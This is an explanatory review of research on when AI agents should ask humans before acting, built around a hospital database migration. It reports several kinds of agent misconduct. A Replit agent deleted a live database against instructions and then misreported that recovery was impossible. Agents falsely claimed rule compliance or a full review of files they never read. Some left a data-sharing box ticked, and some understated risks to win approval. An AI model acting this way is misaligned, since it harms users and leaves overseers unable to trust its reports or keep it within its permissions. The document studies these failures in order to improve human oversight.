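where *p* is the chance that the guess is right, *L* is the loss if it is wrong and *c* is the cost of the interruption. Here the agent should ask unless it is more than 99.3% sure. It should never ask about the order in which to copy the tables if a wrong guess would cost only $20.

The agent needs only rough prices to decide whether to ask the manager, who might object to putting a price on lost records. It estimates the expected loss at 29 times the cost of asking, so asking would still be right if that estimate were ten times too high. The agent would need much more accurate prices to choose on her behalf.

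If the manager is asleep and waiting until morning would cost $4,000, the agent should guess rather than wait for her answer. Guessing is also safer when the manager can undo the decision. If she could stop the shutdown after an hour and switch to running both systems, a wrong guess would cost about $5,000, and the expected loss would fall to about $1,000.

The rule works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. Suppose it is 99.5% sure of a quiet weekend when the true chance is 80%. It calculates an expected loss of $72.50 and doesn't ask, although the real expected loss is $2,900. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a similar threshold for an agent that updates its estimated chance of success as it works. In the proof, the method's success depends on how accurate those estimates are. However, that agent hands difficult work to a stronger model rather than to a person.

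Language models differ widely in how readily they hand over a decision. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that the implicit threshold for doing so differed by 25 percentage points between two Qwen3.5 models and by 38 points between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini. Size did not predict the threshold, and one model could be overconfident while a larger one from the same family was underconfident. The tests used only predictions with two possible answers, which are much simpler than choosing a migration plan. Still, a hospital that upgrades its agent should check whether the new model asks more or less often than the old one.

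### Whether agents ask when they should

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), agents passed 75–89% of tasks when they had all the information they needed, but only 4–24% when some of it was missing and they had to decide whether to ask for it. Most agents never asked, and produced plausible but incorrect work.

The benchmark's score also penalises unnecessary questions. If an agent asks 50 questions to find all five real gaps, only 10% of its questions are useful. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on a version of this score improved both the model's questions and its results, including on kinds of tasks it wasn't trained on. But the agents in this benchmark lacked information, whereas the migration agent might have all the facts and still not know what the manager prefers.

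*DelegationBench* (2026) used 156 made-up scenarios to test when agents should act and when they should ask. Every model asked the user less often when it was acting than when it was judging a proposed action. So if the manager asks the agent beforehand whether it would consult her about a risk to the data, its answer may be too reassuring. Three computer science students labelled the right decisions, and other people might label some of them differently. Different labels would not affect the gap between judging and acting, because it comes from comparing each model with itself.

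An agent can also notice a problem and continue without asking. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested six agents on 16 manipulative web pages, such as one with a box already ticked to share the user's data. Two agents, based on Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3, noted the ticked box in their reasoning but left it ticked. OpenAI's Operator agent paused to ask the user in five of the 16 tasks and Anthropic's computer-use agent in four, because their developers had built in confirmation for sensitive actions. The other four agents, built from general language models, never paused for such confirmation.

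An agent may even ignore explicit instructions. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. We can't tell from one incident how often this happens, but it is a good reason not to assume that an agent will stay within its permissions.

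### Options with predicted outcomes

Once the agent has decided to ask, it has to describe what each option could lead to. *From Task Allocation to Risk Clearing* (Vassiliades, 2026) proposes a standard format in which people, robots and software agents list what they can do and predict the possible outcomes of each option. In one example, a drone offers to survey a stairwell within six minutes. It reports a 90% chance of success, a warning about smoke and an 82% chance of meeting the deadline, whereas a single score would not show the 18% chance that it will be late.

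A central program, the clearinghouse, then selects the option with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}[U(G)] - \lambda\,\rho(G),$$

where *G* is the uncertain outcome, *U* measures how useful it is, ρ measures its risk, and λ sets how strongly the program avoids risk. In simpler versions, agents report only a few figures, or the clearinghouse learns the risks from past results.

Somebody still has to choose λ, the dollar weight on ρ, the chance of losing records. On a quiet weekend, downtime and expenses come to $5,000 for shutting the system down and $2,250 for copying it while staff use it. The clearinghouse picks the riskier copy if λ is $100,000 and the shutdown if λ is $1 million. Vassiliades wants people to be able to query or override the program's decisions. A hospital could go further by showing the manager the predictions and letting her choose.

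The proposal includes no experiments. Vassiliades suggests testing it in a simulated disaster, partly to see how well the predictions match the results. Vassiliades also warns that competing agents may understate the chance of rare, serious harm. If the migration agent reported a 0.2% chance of losing records during the copy instead of 2%, that option would look best on both quiet and busy weekends.

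To discourage this, Vassiliades recommends scoring rules that reward accurate probabilities. One is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and an agent gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. But the penalty for understating a rare risk can be tiny. If the true chance is 2%, an accurate forecast scores 0.0196 on average, while a forecast of 0.2% scores 0.0199. Past results may not reveal the error either, because there is a 36% chance that 50 such copies would all succeed.

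### Gaps in what agents report

The agent also decides which options to list. If it leaves out the option of running both systems, a manager facing a busy weekend would choose to copy the records while staff use them. She would accept 20 times the risk of losing them without knowing that another $13,000 could have avoided it. She can't tell from the list that an option is missing, just as she couldn't tell if an objective had been left out.

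Most tests of agents' honesty look at reports on completed work, which are easier to check than lists of options. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of the reports on incomplete runs were misleading, because the agent either claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't mention what it had skipped. Agents that overclaimed were also more likely to miss defects the researchers had planted. The manager's risk figures could also be wrong if the agent based them on backups it never opened.

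*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined what agents wrote after breaking a rule. These are the results for five models:

| Model | Reports | Falsely claimed compliance | Described the action but not as a violation | Disclosed the violation | Left it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 20 | 12 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
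| Muse Glimmer 30B | 19 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The agents rarely left the action out of their reports. Describing the action without calling it a violation is better than falsely claiming compliance, but it helps only a reader who knows the rule and reads carefully. Two other models, Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, never falsely claimed compliance, although the researchers judged only ten runs from Qwen and five from DeepSeek.

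Models that broke rules more often also tended to disclose their violations less often. The six with the most violations each disclosed them in at most nine of 19 or 20 reports, while the other six each did so in most of their reports. An operator who compares agents by the violations they admit would therefore underestimate the difference between them. The samples are small, and the researchers chose them to study persistent agents, so the figures don't show how often agents misreport in general.

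*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) analysed 5,115 sessions with coding agents and found that the agents' reports mentioned only 9.4% of their actions on average. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical report made four claims, so much of the omission was ordinary summarising. Reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code. Only 5.3% of claims concerned something the agent had *not* done. An operator needs more of these claims, because she would learn from them about unread files and rejected options.

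False reports also occur outside tests. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified users' complaints and found 679 cases, or 10.3%, in which an agent had misstated its own actions. One user discovered that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. People post complaints when something goes wrong, so the figure doesn't measure how common the problem is.

The manager can protect herself by asking for evidence other than the agent's own account. The software that runs the agent can record which files the agent opened, and a trial conversion on a copy of the records can show how many fail. She may still not learn about an option that the agent never considered, so a colleague who knows databases should review the list of options before an expensive decision.

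### Approval fatigue and narrowed attention

Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different agent-building teams for *The Perils of Agency*. Seven described having users confirm, approve or revise an agent's actions while it was running, for example before it ran a command to delete something. More of the developers, fifteen, limited the agent to predetermined actions or responses.

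The developers found that such limits often made their agents less useful. Thirteen said mature controls didn't exist yet. Another 14 described automatic checks, often by a second language model, but 17 developers worried that their controls were inconsistent. Lee and colleagues asked each developer to analyse the controls for only one risk, so more than seven of the products may have used human approval. All the participants worked at one company and had experience addressing risks, so teams elsewhere may do less.

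*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews 22 systems and identifies six common features of their interfaces. Some show the agent's plan and actions, or let the user interrupt and take over. Others let users set rules for when the agent needs approval. In "watch mode", the user has to supervise while the agent works with sensitive information. Feng and colleagues warn that too many interruptions disrupt people's work and that users who are supposed to watch may become complacent. An agent might also learn to nudge users towards approval. The review doesn't measure how people use these designs.

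Tang and colleagues had 22 participants complete eight tasks alone and supervise OpenAI's agent on eight others, all on web pages with manipulative designs. To avoid delays, the researchers showed participants recordings of the agent. They counted letting a recording play as approval and skipping it as disagreement.

With supervision, people avoided the manipulation more often on ten of the 16 pages, equally often on four and less often on two. The largest improvement, from 33% to 80%, was for settings ticked by default. But each figure comes from roughly ten people, so small differences could be due to chance. Tang and colleagues also picked the agent that did best in their earlier tests, and a weaker agent would have left its supervisors with more to catch.

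Supervision also narrowed people's attention. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks where they supervised the agent, compared with 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and the web page, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Tang and colleagues warn that confirmations become "blind approvals" without better information.

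Approval fatigue occurs when people review requests less carefully because they receive so many. None of these three studies measured it directly. Lee and colleagues interviewed developers, Feng and colleagues examined interfaces, and Tang and colleagues' sessions lasted only about an hour. To measure it, researchers would have to mix bad requests in with many routine ones and see whether people catch fewer of the bad ones over several weeks.

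Participants were happy for the agent to find information and fill in forms, but wanted to choose for themselves when money was involved or several options were reasonable. One asked for the top three choices. For the database manager, this suggests a single question about the old records rather than 40 requests to approve commands.

The question could list the three options with their downtime, cost and risk, along with the evidence for each figure and what the agent hasn't checked. If the hospital has set a 1% limit on the chance of losing records, the agent should mark copying the records while the system is in use as ruled out. The manager knows that a marathon will keep the emergency department busy all weekend, which the agent had no way of knowing. She has a colleague check the list and the results of a trial conversion, then decides to run both systems for a week. Until she answers,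 the agent leaves the old system running.

### When to take back control

The agent now has a week of work to do, and more may go wrong. Yan and colleagues model this situation by assuming that errors come in clusters. If an agent misreads a file, for example, it may use the wrong information in its next step. In simplified form, the rate of errors at time *t* is

$$\text{rate}(t) = \mu + \sum_i \alpha\, e^{-\beta (t-t_i)},$$

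where μ is the normal rate, each past error at time *t*ᵢ adds α, and β determines how quickly the effect fades. Suppose the normal rate is 0.1 errors an hour and each error adds 0.5, an effect that halves every hour. The rate jumps to 0.6 after one error and falls to about 0.16 three hours later. Two errors in quick succession raise it to nearly 1.1, so the manager has more reason to step in then than after an isolated mistake.

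Yan and colleagues trained a program to decide how urgently to switch between human and AI control. It weighed the quality of the work against instability and the costs of supervision and switching. In simulation, the program did better than leaving either the AI or the human in charge throughout. When the AI started in control, humans had control 0.9% of the time if errors clustered half as strongly as at baseline, 46.4% at baseline and 73.6% at 1.5 times the baseline. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline cut human time from 76.0% to 13.7%. Hospitals could therefore need different schedules.

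They also used real logs, but only to predict errors. Information about past errors improved predictions for 78 coding sessions and for a separate benchmark of 950 runs. They did not test whether people should have taken control in those sessions. The simulation also assumed that careful checking makes errors less likely to spread and that the supervisor sees each error immediately. If the agent falsely reports compliance, the manager may see no errors and leave it in charge when she should step in. Yan and colleagues leave delayed detection to future work and note that critical incidents may need an immediate override, which their model doesn't include.

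### Trade-offs produced by selection

An agent's willingness to ask may depend on which agents companies have kept and copied. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model a population of copies that must choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct when the two conflict. In each generation, the environment rewards one of these actions, and only the copies that took it reproduce.

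Suppose the environment rewards the task in 80% of generations and the rule in 20%. A single copy does best by always completing the task. But if every copy does so, the whole population disappears the first time the environment rewards the rule. If a share *f* of copies completes the task, the population's long-run growth depends on

$$0.8\ln f + 0.2\ln(1-f),$$

which is highest when *f* is 0.8. Selection therefore favours a population in which 80% of copies complete the task and 20% follow the rule. No designer or operator chose that split, and a manager who always wants the agent to respect a limit on data risk would get her way from only one copy in five.

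If a test environment rewards only completed tasks, the result is worse for the manager, because selection then favours copies that never follow the rule. The same reasoning suggests that a company that keeps the agents that finish the most migrations, and gives no credit for justified questions, could end up with agents that guess, even if nobody wanted them to ask less.

Agents in the model can also learn from what people reward, but later training can weaken what they learned. If an agent's experience amounts to one reward for completing the task and 99 for following the rule, and it acts in those proportions, it breaks the rule 1% of the time. This rises to 10% after ten more rewards for completing tasks, and to 50% after 98 in total. An agent with ten times as much experience of people's rewards would change a tenth as fast, but one that forgets old experience would change faster. A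 fixed prohibition would prevent violations, but it could not adapt if the designer had made a mistake.

The 80% split depends on all copies facing the same reward and on unrewarded copies leaving no successors. If all copies face the same reward in only half of generations, the best split is 88%. Brennan and colleagues tested related ideas in small neural networks, and acknowledge that their results don't show that the same process occurs in deployed language models. A developer could look for this process by recording how often successive versions ask justified questions and how many tasks they finish.
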